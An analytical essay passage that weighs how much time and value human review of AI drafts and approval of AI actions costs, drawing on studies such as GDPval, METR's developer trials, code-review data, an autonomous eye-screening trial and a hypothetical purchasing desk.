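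Deaths are too rare for the same comparison. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in RAND's *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo reported a total of 127 million miles in its February report. Staged expansion therefore gives good evidence about common accidents long before the worst ones, and a company has to keep expanding to collect evidence about the worst.

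Cars in a fleet can also all make the same mistake. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported at least 19 cases. Waymo could correct every car with an update, which is impossible with human drivers, but until then every car had the same fault, and a child could have stepped out in front of any of them. If a company runs fewer cars at each stage, they will repeat an error fewer times before the company finds the cause.

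A staged approach can fail, as it did at Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of one of Cruise's driverless cars. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is usually sensible after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. The state's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not at first shown it the video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this.

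California could easily revoke Cruise's permit, though this did nothing for the woman who was hurt. It could act promptly only because it learned what had happened. Utah also needs to find out about mistakes, but its evidence is weaker because most of what it knows about Doctronic's mistakes comes from Doctronic's own doctors. Before the state lets the software send renewals that nobody has checked, it needs someone independent to look for patients harmed by wrong renewals.

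## Measuring what drafts and proposals are worth

In Bun's move to Rust, the job interviews in the Philippines and the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, an AI did the preparation and a person took the step that was hard to undo. The value of this arrangement depends on how much of the person's time it saves and how many mistakes the person misses.

### What counts as time saved

A draft saves less time than it first appears to, because someone has to ask for it, wait for it, check it and repair it:

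time saved = unaided time − (time to specify + time to wait + time to check + time to repair)

If the person can do other work while waiting, they lose little time. This sum leaves out mistakes the person misses, and missing them even makes the saving look larger, because nobody spends time fixing them. Missed mistakes therefore need to be counted separately.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) argues that people should always consider the time saved together with the errors that got through. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. This saved him 44 seconds, but one morning he lost two minutes putting a bandage on his throat.

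Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Measured by time alone, the second analyst saved 28 minutes more than the first, but her brief still contains the two wrong figures.

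Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong figure does. Lijo divides the average time saved per task by the increase in the share of finished work that contains an error. The result is a break-even value, the largest loss an escaped error can cause before the help stops being worthwhile. If AI saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors in every 100 tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes over those 100 tasks, so it is worth using as long as each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to put right. A wrong colour on a slide takes far less time than that to fix, but a wrong dose of medicine can do harm that far outweighs the time saved.

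The break-even time for fixing an AI's wrong answer can be short. In an early experiment with GPT-4, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the answer right. Those given GPT-4 and some prompting advice took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. By Lijo's calculation, AI was worth using on this problem only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

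### GDPval and the hundredfold headline

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is useful for judging drafts because each task ends in a finished file that a person could check before using. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, including accountants, editors and property agents. These occupations are in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. One accounting task is to prepare a profit-and-loss report on a music tour.

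OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. The professionals estimated that these took an average of 404 minutes each, and other experts checked the estimates. To grade the models' work, experts in the same occupation read the request and its source files, then ranked two or more unlabelled results. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed on the winner only 71% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

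None of this work required an irreversible action. The benchmark leaves out tasks that involve talking to other people or using a company's private software. It therefore measures roughly what a draft-only agent could contribute to office work, at least when someone has written complete instructions.

OpenAI said in its announcement, which Lijo quotes, that the most advanced models could complete the tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. The paper's figure for GPT-5 is 90 times faster, because the model needed about 4.5 minutes and the expert needed 404. But that comparison doesn't account for the quality of the result or the time someone would need to check it.

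Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what would be left of the advantage if an expert reviewed each draft. They took the review time from their graders, who needed 109 minutes on average. If w is the share of drafts that are better than the expert's own work, and the expert redoes the rest from scratch, the expected time is:

drafting time + review time + (1 − w) × unaided time

GPT-5's drafts won 39% of the time, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert finishes 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If she instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, she needs about 2.6 attempts and 291 minutes on average, which makes her 1.39 times as fast.

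| Model | Drafts that beat the expert | Speed of the draft alone | One draft, then redo | Repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-4o produced drafts the fastest of the models, but it would have slowed the expert down. She would have had to read eight of its drafts on average to find a good one, and in that time she could have done the job twice herself. GPT-5's drafts cost 474 times less than the expert's work, but once the cost of reviewing drafts and redoing bad ones is included, the whole job is only 1.18 to 1.63 times cheaper.

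Some of the assumptions are unfavorable to the AI. An expert may not need a draft that is better than her own work, and she can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. When other experts rated the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to human work, they most often found them acceptable but not as good. The calculation also omits the time that many firms would spend reviewing the human expert's work.

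Other assumptions make drafts look more valuable. Real requests are often vague, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut its instructions to less than half their length. The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every bad draft, so it ignores the harm from any she misses. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or nearly 2% of all its drafts, as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. If a reviewer catches such a draft, the firm loses only the time it takes to redo the work, but if an agent acted on it without review, the firm might have no chance to repair the damage.

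### Why better drafts run into a ceiling

Suppose every draft were perfect and arrived at once. An expert who still reviewed each one would spend 109 minutes on a task that used to take 404, so she could work at most 404/109, or about 3.7, times as fast. With GPT-5's drafting time included, the limit is 3.56. Lijo states the general rule:

greatest possible speed-up = unaided time ÷ (time to specify + time to wait + time to check)

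The quality of the draft, which does not appear in this formula, affects only how close the person gets to the limit. For GPT-5, the range runs from 1.12, if the expert must redo every losing draft from scratch, to 3.56, if repairs take no time. The rule is a version of Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to argue that slow human decisions hold back fast machines.

The limit of 3.7 applies to one way of working, and checking would probably take less than 109 minutes for some jobs. The graders saw each task for the first time and had at least two results to compare. Someone who had set the task might check a single draft much faster, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviewers to speed up with practice. If checking took 40 minutes, the limit would be about ten.

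Firms can therefore raise the ceiling by making drafts easier to check. An agent can link each figure in a report to the page it came from, or deliver its code with tests. Bun's tests, an extreme case, let Sumner accept a change far too long to review line by line. The ceiling of 3.7 also applies only if someone reviews everything. A firm can skip some reviews, which is much safer when it could still undo a mistake.

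### What newer models have changed

Drafts have improved a great deal since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. It reports a smaller speed advantage, with the model working more than 11 times as fast as an expert, still at less than 1% of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports shares of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its newest flagship model, do not include GDPval.

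If a tie with the expert counts as good enough, GPT-5.5's score can go into the earlier formula. With instant drafts, the expert would spend 109 minutes on review and an average of 61 on redoing failures, so she would work about 2.4 times as fast as she does unaided. If each draft took up to 37 minutes, as GPT-5.2's speed implies, and she could do nothing else while waiting, she would work about twice as fast. Both figures are well above the earlier 1.12, but that figure used a stricter standard. With instant drafts, review would take nearly two thirds of her time, so even a perfect model could save her only the 61 minutes spent on redoing failures.

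These figures are calculations, and nobody timed an expert who worked in exactly this way. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a measurement. It uses records of experts who did the 220 public tasks alone and of others who did them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in a chat window. The times include prompting, waiting, checking and correcting. With occupations weighted by economic size, experts with AI spent about 23% less time, which makes them 1.3 times as fast.

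That is much less than the formula predicts for models this good. One reason may be that the experts spent some of the time they saved on improving the work. An AI system built on another model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat the AI-assisted work only about half as often as it matched or beat the unaided work. The evidence is limited because different people worked with and without AI, and the judge was an AI model that agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases. An agent that can open files and test its own work might also save more time than a chat window.

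### Drafts in customer service and medicine

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-service workers who received suggested replies from an AI and remained in charge of the conversation. According to Lijo's summary of their results, less-skilled workers solved about 30% more problems per hour, and the quality of their work rose. The most skilled workers gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

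A likely explanation is that suggestions give new workers knowledge that experienced workers already have. For experienced workers, they are mostly extra reading. A firm that wants to know what drafts are worth should measure their effect on its own staff, because an average across all workers can hide a large gain for some and a loss for others.

The study also shows that drafts can be useful even when a job consists of many small irreversible steps. But solving 30% more problems per hour means spending about 23% less time on each, so people still did most of the work. An AI that answered simple questions on its own could in principle save much more time, but the study doesn't show how good its answers would have been.

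Drafts can also be useful when they save no time. Lijo cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning. In a hospital, that improvement could easily be worth the extra time.

### The developers who got slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

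The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The work instead took 19% longer with AI, yet after the study the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. A manager who asks her staff whether drafts save time may therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

Lijo reproduced the 19% from METR's published data, but found a loss of 24% when he compared total hours instead of the typical job. He also showed that, because each job was done only once, either with AI or without it, the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of jobs.

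The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time.

METR believes the real saving was larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to stay out of the experiment. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI.

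Other methods give higher numbers, which are harder to interpret. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 sessions in which seven METR technical staff used the coding agent Claude Code. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. Comparing those estimates with the time people actually spent implied that they worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, depending on the person. The researcher who did the analysis treats this as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

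Epoch AI, a research institute, gives one reason for such caution in a similar analysis of work on OpenAI's Codex. Some of the code would not have been worth writing without AI, so the agent did not save anyone the time needed to write it. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to build an interactive chart that would have taken a researcher two days. If she would never have spent two days on it, she has gained only the chart, which may be worth an hour of her time or almost nothing.

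METR (2026) tried to allow for this by asking 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026, how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* gives the reported gain in value as 1.4 to 2 times. These are the workers' own estimates, though, and METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be far off.

A draft is also worth little until someone uses it. O'Reilly reports that CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests software, analyzed 28 million runs. Total activity rose by 59%, but activity on the main version of the software fell by 7% for the median team. The share of builds that succeeded also fell, to 70.8%, the lowest in five years, which suggests that many of the changes were not ready to release. People who think agents need more freedom could still blame slow human approval for some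 of the drop in activity on the main version.

None of these studies compared having an AI write a draft with having it finish the job alone, so they can't show what share of an agent's possible value a draft provides.

### The hours saved at the purchasing desk

At the hypothetical purchasing desk, drafts alone save about 82% of the buyers' time. A buyer takes 90 minutes to handle an order by hand and 15 minutes to check an agent's draft. One draft in ten takes another ten minutes to repair, which adds one minute to the average order. The desk's 40 weekly orders therefore take 40 × 16 = 640 minutes, or about 10.7 hours, instead of 60 hours.

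Even an agent that placed every order correctly without any check could save only the remaining 10.7 hours, or 18% of the original total. A better draft-only agent would also help little, because the buyers already work at 5.6 times their unaided speed and the ceiling for this desk is 90/15, or six times.

The desk does so much better than the experts in GDPval mainly because its drafts are usually right and the wrong ones are easy to repair. Changing the assumptions shows which of them matter most:

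| Assumption | Buyers' hours a week | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 10.7 | 82% |
| The buyer spends five minutes on instructions for each order | 14.0 | 77% |
| The buyer redoes each wrong draft from scratch, in 90 minutes | 16.0 | 73% |
| Checking takes 27% of the unaided time, as in GDPval | 16.9 | 72% |
| Six drafts in ten are wrong, and the buyer redoes them from scratch | 46.0 | 23% |

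Slower checks and longer repairs reduce the saving only moderately as long as nine drafts in ten are right. If most drafts are wrong and the buyer has to start again each time, most of the saving disappears. A firm can find out which case applies by testing the agent on a few weeks of past orders before letting it contact suppliers.

The 82% also depends on the buyers catching every wrong draft. Suppose one more wrong order a week gets through than when the buyers did everything by hand. The drafts save 49.3 hours of buyers' time a week, worth just under $2,000 at $40 an hour, so they are still worthwhile if the mistake costs less than that. The desk could probably return a box of standard screws for much less, but a batch of made-to-order brackets could cost more.

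The figure leaves out the price of the agent, the work of setting it up and any harm from orders that wait for a buyer. It also leaves out requests for quotes, which a buyer would have to send under a strict draft-only rule, so the agent will save less time than the average on orders that need several quotes. The 49 hours are valuable only if the buyers have something useful to do with them, such as looking for cheaper suppliers, or if the firm can manage with fewer buyers.

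## Measuring what is lost when a person must approve each step

The buyers at the purchasing desk spend 10.7 hours a week checking the agent's drafts, down from the 60 hours they used to spend on orders. Checking is the only human work left in ordering, so a firm that wanted the same buyers to handle more orders would have to reduce the checking.

### Advisers and co-workers

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, built an economic model of what happens when AI may only give advice. Each person in the model has a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1. Each piece of work poses a problem whose difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. A person who knows enough solves the problem and produces one unit of output, so someone with z = 0.6 solves 60% of problems alone. Someone who is stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, and each question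 takes up a fraction h of the adviser's working time. Workers with knowledge z get stuck on a share 1 − z of their problems, so one adviser can serve n of them:

n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

Ide and Talamàs model AI as adding a large supply of identical agents. An autonomous agent can be a co-worker, which takes on work itself, or an adviser, which helps people who are stuck. A non-autonomous agent can only be an adviser. They assume there is more computing power than people can make use of.

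Total output is higher when AI agents are autonomous. If they may only advise, there are more advisers than people with questions, and the surplus agents sit idle instead of doing work of their own.

The least knowledgeable workers do better when AI can only advise, also because of the idle agents. In one of the paper's illustrations, the AI can solve 85% of problems, and each question takes up half of an adviser's time. A worker who can't solve anything alone asks about every problem, so one AI agent can advise two such workers, who together produce 1.7 units. If the agent can also work by itself, it can produce 0.85 units alone, so a firm has to pay that much to use it as an adviser. That leaves 0.425 for each worker. If agents can only advise, the idle ones drive the price of advice down to zero, and each worker keeps 0.85.

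In the model, experts do better when AI is autonomous. Someone who can solve 95% of problems could supervise about 13 of these agents, because they would need her help with only 15% of their work. After paying for the agents, she would keep about 1.33 units of output, compared with the 0.95 she could produce alone. An AI that only advises gives her no agents to supervise and may compete with her as an adviser. The model fits the customer-service study, in which suggested replies helped the less-skilled workers most.

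The result about total output isn't surprising, since autonomy only adds an option, as in Gwern's proof that agents are at least as good as tools. The model also leaves out the main reason for requiring approval, which is that mistakes can do damage. In the model, a failed attempt produces no output but causes no harm, and an agent that can't solve a problem always asks for help. An agent can also be autonomous without being allowed to act irreversibly. If it drafts forty contracts overnight, it is doing a co-worker's job, even if a lawyer signs them all.

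The model can still be used to estimate roughly how much is lost when a person must approve everything. If the expert had to check every result from every agent, and each check took as long as answering a question, she could supervise only two agents instead of 13. The difference depends on the agents asking for help when they need it, which real agents often fail to do.

### More code than people can review

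Software companies keep detailed records of who approved what. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which is a proposal to add it to the main version of a program. A colleague reviews the proposal, and someone then merges the change.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as before the order. Some of that rise would have happened anyway. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start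 using AI.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer handled about twice as many as before, but the company closed most of the gap with automated AI reviews, so people reviewed a smaller share of the changes:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
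| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also suggest that reviewers turn to AI because they have too many pull requests to read.

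Having people review a smaller share of pull requests did little visible harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and developers did not seem to need more bug fixes after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company could still take this risk because a team can usually reverse a merged change, but relaxing review in the same way would be much more dangerous for payments.

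Many changes to public AI projects also go without human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, so AI explains only part of the difference.

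*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces what happens to the extra code. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and compares each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The figures below are for developers who used all three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task alone.

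| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. At that elasticity, if a stage of production depends equally on both, doubling the AI's output without adding human effort would raise the stage's output by 21%. Unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

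This is good evidence that people are the bottleneck, but besides approving work, they also decide what to build and when it is ready. One release can also contain many changes. Removing the reviewers might not have created much value. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them yet.

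### An eye clinic with and without the AI's decision

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly what happens when an AI is allowed to decide. The trial took place at a busy eye hospital in Bangladesh where patients come without appointments. On 105 clinic days, an AI examined photographs of the retinas of 993 patients with diabetes, looking for damage that needs a specialist.

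On 51 of those days, chosen at random, patients went home without seeing the specialist if the AI found no such damage. On the other 54 days, everyone saw the specialist whatever the AI found. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist-hour on days when patients could go home on the AI's result alone, 40% more than the 1.14 it completed on the other days. Across all the clinic's patients, including those without diabetes, the gain was 21%.

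The specialists saw about 1.12 diabetes patients an hour in both groups. The whole gain came from the 331 patients whom the AI sent home, who were two thirds of the participants on the days when the AI decided.

This makes a good case for letting an AI decide, but the trial had no group in which a specialist glanced at the AI's result and approved it. A quick look at two photographs might have kept most of the gain. The clinic also did not schedule more treatments per day when the AI decided, so the increase in completed visits did not lead to more treatment during the trial. The trial involved only three specialists at one hospital, and at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

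The AI's mistakes were also fairly easy to correct. It missed about six of every 100 cases that human graders found, and a missed patient can lose sight if the disease is not treated in time. But the disease usually develops slowly, and the researchers advised everyone the AI sent home to have another eye exam in three months. The AI did not treat anyone itself, but closed the cases that seemed healthy and passed the rest to a specialist.

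Such systems have since spread. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that, according to the maker, more than 1,000 clinics have used this one, and that the maker accepts contractual liability for its results. But *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also removes a continual source of feedback. If no doctor looks at the healthy-looking cases, the clinic may not find out which ones the AI got wrong.

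### When a person has the last word

Approval can also make decisions less accurate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

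In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people and an AI tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In another, the task was identifying birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

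The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before most of today's agents, but later reviews report similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, in which clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews experiments on matching photographs of faces and reports that people with AI help never did better than the AI alone.

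These results don't show that a firm should drop approval wherever the AI is more accurate, because average accuracy doesn't reflect how much each error costs. A reviewer who wrongly rejects four good orders but stops a ruinous one has lowered the desk's accuracy and may have saved the firm. For frequent, low-stakes decisions, though, average accuracy is roughly what matters, so a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI makes results worse.

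How the person takes part matters too. In the health-care meta-analysis, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's result alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. A draft-only agent normally hands over finished work, which may be the weaker arrangement. A buyer could decide what she would order before looking at the draft, but this would take longer, so it makes most sense for the few orders that nobody can cancel.

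Another option is to divide the cases between a person and an AI, as the eye clinic did. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, the person and the AI together did better on average than either alone, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

### When a check is worth its time

Lijo shows how to calculate when a check saves more time than it takes. Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, and κ the average number of minutes a reviewer needs to find an error when there is one. An error she finds takes R minutes to repair, and one she misses takes up c minutes later. Each minute of checking is less likely to turn up an error than the one before, because she has probably already found any that are easy to see. She should stop when another minute of checking would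 save less than a minute of later trouble.

If even the first minute isn't worth it, she shouldn't check at all. This happens when the error rate is below a threshold:

q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

In Lijo's example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to repair it, and 600 to deal with one that is missed. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. A firm needs evidence that its agent is this reliable. To show it with 95% confidence, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

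The formula also shows why recoverability matters so much for the cost of approval, since c is small when someone can easily undo a mistake. The table keeps Lijo's other numbers and changes only c:

| Cost of an escaped error | A check pays if the error rate is above | Clean drafts needed to stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | Never | None |
| 1 hour | 10% | 29 |
| 10 hours (Lijo's example) | 0.85% | 352 |
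| 100 hours | 0.08% | About 3,600 |

In the first row, a mistake is almost as easy to repair later as it is now, so the check wastes time even if the agent is often wrong. In the last row, a firm might need years of drafts without mistakes before it could safely stop checking.

Above the threshold, a reviewer who knows the true error rate leaves errors in the same share of finished work however good the agent is. If 10% of drafts are wrong, she should spend about 12 minutes on each, and if 2% are wrong, about four. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. A better agent therefore saves her time without making the finished work more accurate. To let fewer errors through, the firm has to make them easier to find, for example with linked sources.

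A reviewer who trusts the agent too much can lose the firm more time than one who trusts it too little. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong but she believes only 1% are. She checks each one for less than a minute and lets through errors in about 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many as she should. She appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, but the extra errors later lose the firm about 46 minutes a draft, for a net loss of about 34 minutes. A manager who measures only her speed would mistake this loss for a gain. If she instead believes the agent is wrong ten times more often than it is, the firm loses only about seven minutes a draft.

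Lijo tested this by asking an AI to review nine figures in each of a series of business briefs. When he told it the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. This supports the prediction for AI reviewers, but people may behave differently.

The formula works best for ordinary mistakes whose cost a firm can estimate. We can't use it to determine whether the developers who approved so many pull requests without comment were right to do so. They may have judged correctly that a bad change was easy to undo, or they may have trusted the AI too much, and either would have made their reviews faster.

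### Plans that nobody can follow

Counts of pull requests and clinic visits also miss work that an agent never gets to do. Christiano describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done.

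This loss is small in purchasing, where any buyer can understand an order for screws. It would grow in research as AI systems got further ahead of the people who review them, and could eventually be much larger than the loss of the reviewers' time. Nobody has measured it, since it is hard to know what a rejected plan would have achieved.

People don't always need to understand a plan before they try it. Sumner accepted Bun's new code without reading all of it, because he had thorough tests and could go back to the old version. Understanding matters most when a trial is expensive or nobody can undo it, as with a full-sized accelerator. Even then, physicists might be able to build and test one component first. Christiano has proposed that people overseeing an AI's training use copies of it as assistants, so they can judge work they couldn't judge alone. That would reduce the loss, but only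 if the assistants are trustworthy.

### Two ways to count at the purchasing desk

In the purchasing desk example, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much is lost by requiring approval. Suppose the firm lets the agent place the 36 standard orders by itself, while buyers still check the four made-to-order ones.

| Arrangement | Buyers' hours a week | Orders per buyer-hour | Compared with work by hand |
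|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers do everything by hand | 60 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Buyers check every draft | 10.7 | 3.75 | 5.6 times |
| The agent places the 36 standard orders alone | 1.07 | 37.5 | 56 times |

Requiring approval of standard orders cuts output per buyer-hour to a tenth of what it could be, which is a reason to give the agent more freedom. But drafts already save 49.3 of the 58.9 hours that the freer arrangement would save, or 84%, which is a reason to prefer them.

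Orders per buyer-hour is a misleading measure when buyers spend little time on orders. If the agent also placed the four made-to-order purchases, the figure would be infinite, but the buyers would save only another 64 minutes a week. For a desk with only 40 orders to place, hours saved is a better measure.

The ratio matters more if the firm has far more orders than its buyers can handle, as the clinic in Bangladesh had more patients than its specialists could see. With 60 buyer-hours a week, the desk could place 225 orders if buyers checked every draft. If the agent placed nine tenths of the orders alone because they were standard, the desk could place 2,250. A fast-growing online shop might have more orders than its buyers can check, but a factory that needs 40 orders a week could have buyers check them all.

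Neither figure includes the cost of errors. With one draft in ten wrong, the agent would place between three and four wrong standard orders a week. The buyers would save 9.6 hours a week by not checking standard orders, so removing the checks would save money only if a wrong order costs the firm, on average, less than 160 minutes of a buyer's time, or about $107 at $40 an hour. The cost is probably well below that if someone notices the mistake within the day when the desk can still cancel for free, but it could easily be higher if nobody notices until the parts arrive. If the agent got only one standard order in a hundred wrong, removing the checks would save money as long as each mistake cost less than about $1,000.

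## Pricing the delay that approval causes

A buyer at the purchasing desk needs 15 minutes to check a draft, but the draft may wait two hours before she opens it. If nobody needs the parts until next week, the wait costs the firm nothing. Some other actions lose all their value within a second.

### How long an action keeps its value

To price the wait, compare what an action is worth if the agent takes it at once with what it is worth after a person has approved it:

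cost of delay = value if taken at once − value if taken after approval

The result depends on how long people take to respond and how long the action keeps its value. Suppose the desk's supplier ships standard parts the same day if the order arrives by 3 p.m. If the agent finishes a draft order at 10 a.m., a buyer can approve it at 11 without delaying the parts. If the agent finishes at 2:30 p.m., the same one-hour wait delays them by a day.

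In share trading, even a minute's delay can be far too long. Suppose a share sells for $10.00 on one exchange while someone on another exchange will pay $10.02. A program that buys 1,000 shares on the first and sells them on the second earns $20. The gap closes within a fraction of a second, so the whole $20 is lost whether a reviewer takes a minute or only ten seconds to approve the trade.

For the purchasing desk, the cost of delay falls in between. If the agent finishes drafts at an even rate between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. and buyers always take two hours to respond, approval makes the drafts finished between 1 and 3 p.m. miss the supplier's deadline. These are a quarter of the 36 standard orders each week, so if a day's delay costs the firm $20 on average, the nine late orders cost $180 a week. Including this cost, dropping the checks on standard orders saves money only if a wrong order costs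 less than about $157, up from about $107 without it. But the desk could keep the checks and avoid most of the delay by having a buyer work through the waiting drafts in the two hours before the deadline.

Average response times can be misleading. Suppose a manager approves nine out of ten requests within two minutes but takes eight hours to approve the tenth because she is asleep. Her average is about 50 minutes. If an action keeps its value for ten minutes, she is in time for 90% of requests, even though her average is well over the limit. A firm therefore needs to know how often its reviewers miss the deadline, and whether they tend to miss it when the most is at stake.

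### How long working agents can wait

Most of the agents firms were using by 2025 did not need to respond within seconds. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 53 who answered a question about response times for an agent in production or on trial, 66% could accept minutes or longer, and 17% had not set a limit.

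Only five of the 20 teams interviewed needed real-time responses. Some of these built voice agents, which have to keep up with a conversation. Of the other 15, seven had people reviewing the results without time pressure, five had systems that worked in the background, and three combined different arrangements. Some teams collected requests and processed them hourly or overnight.

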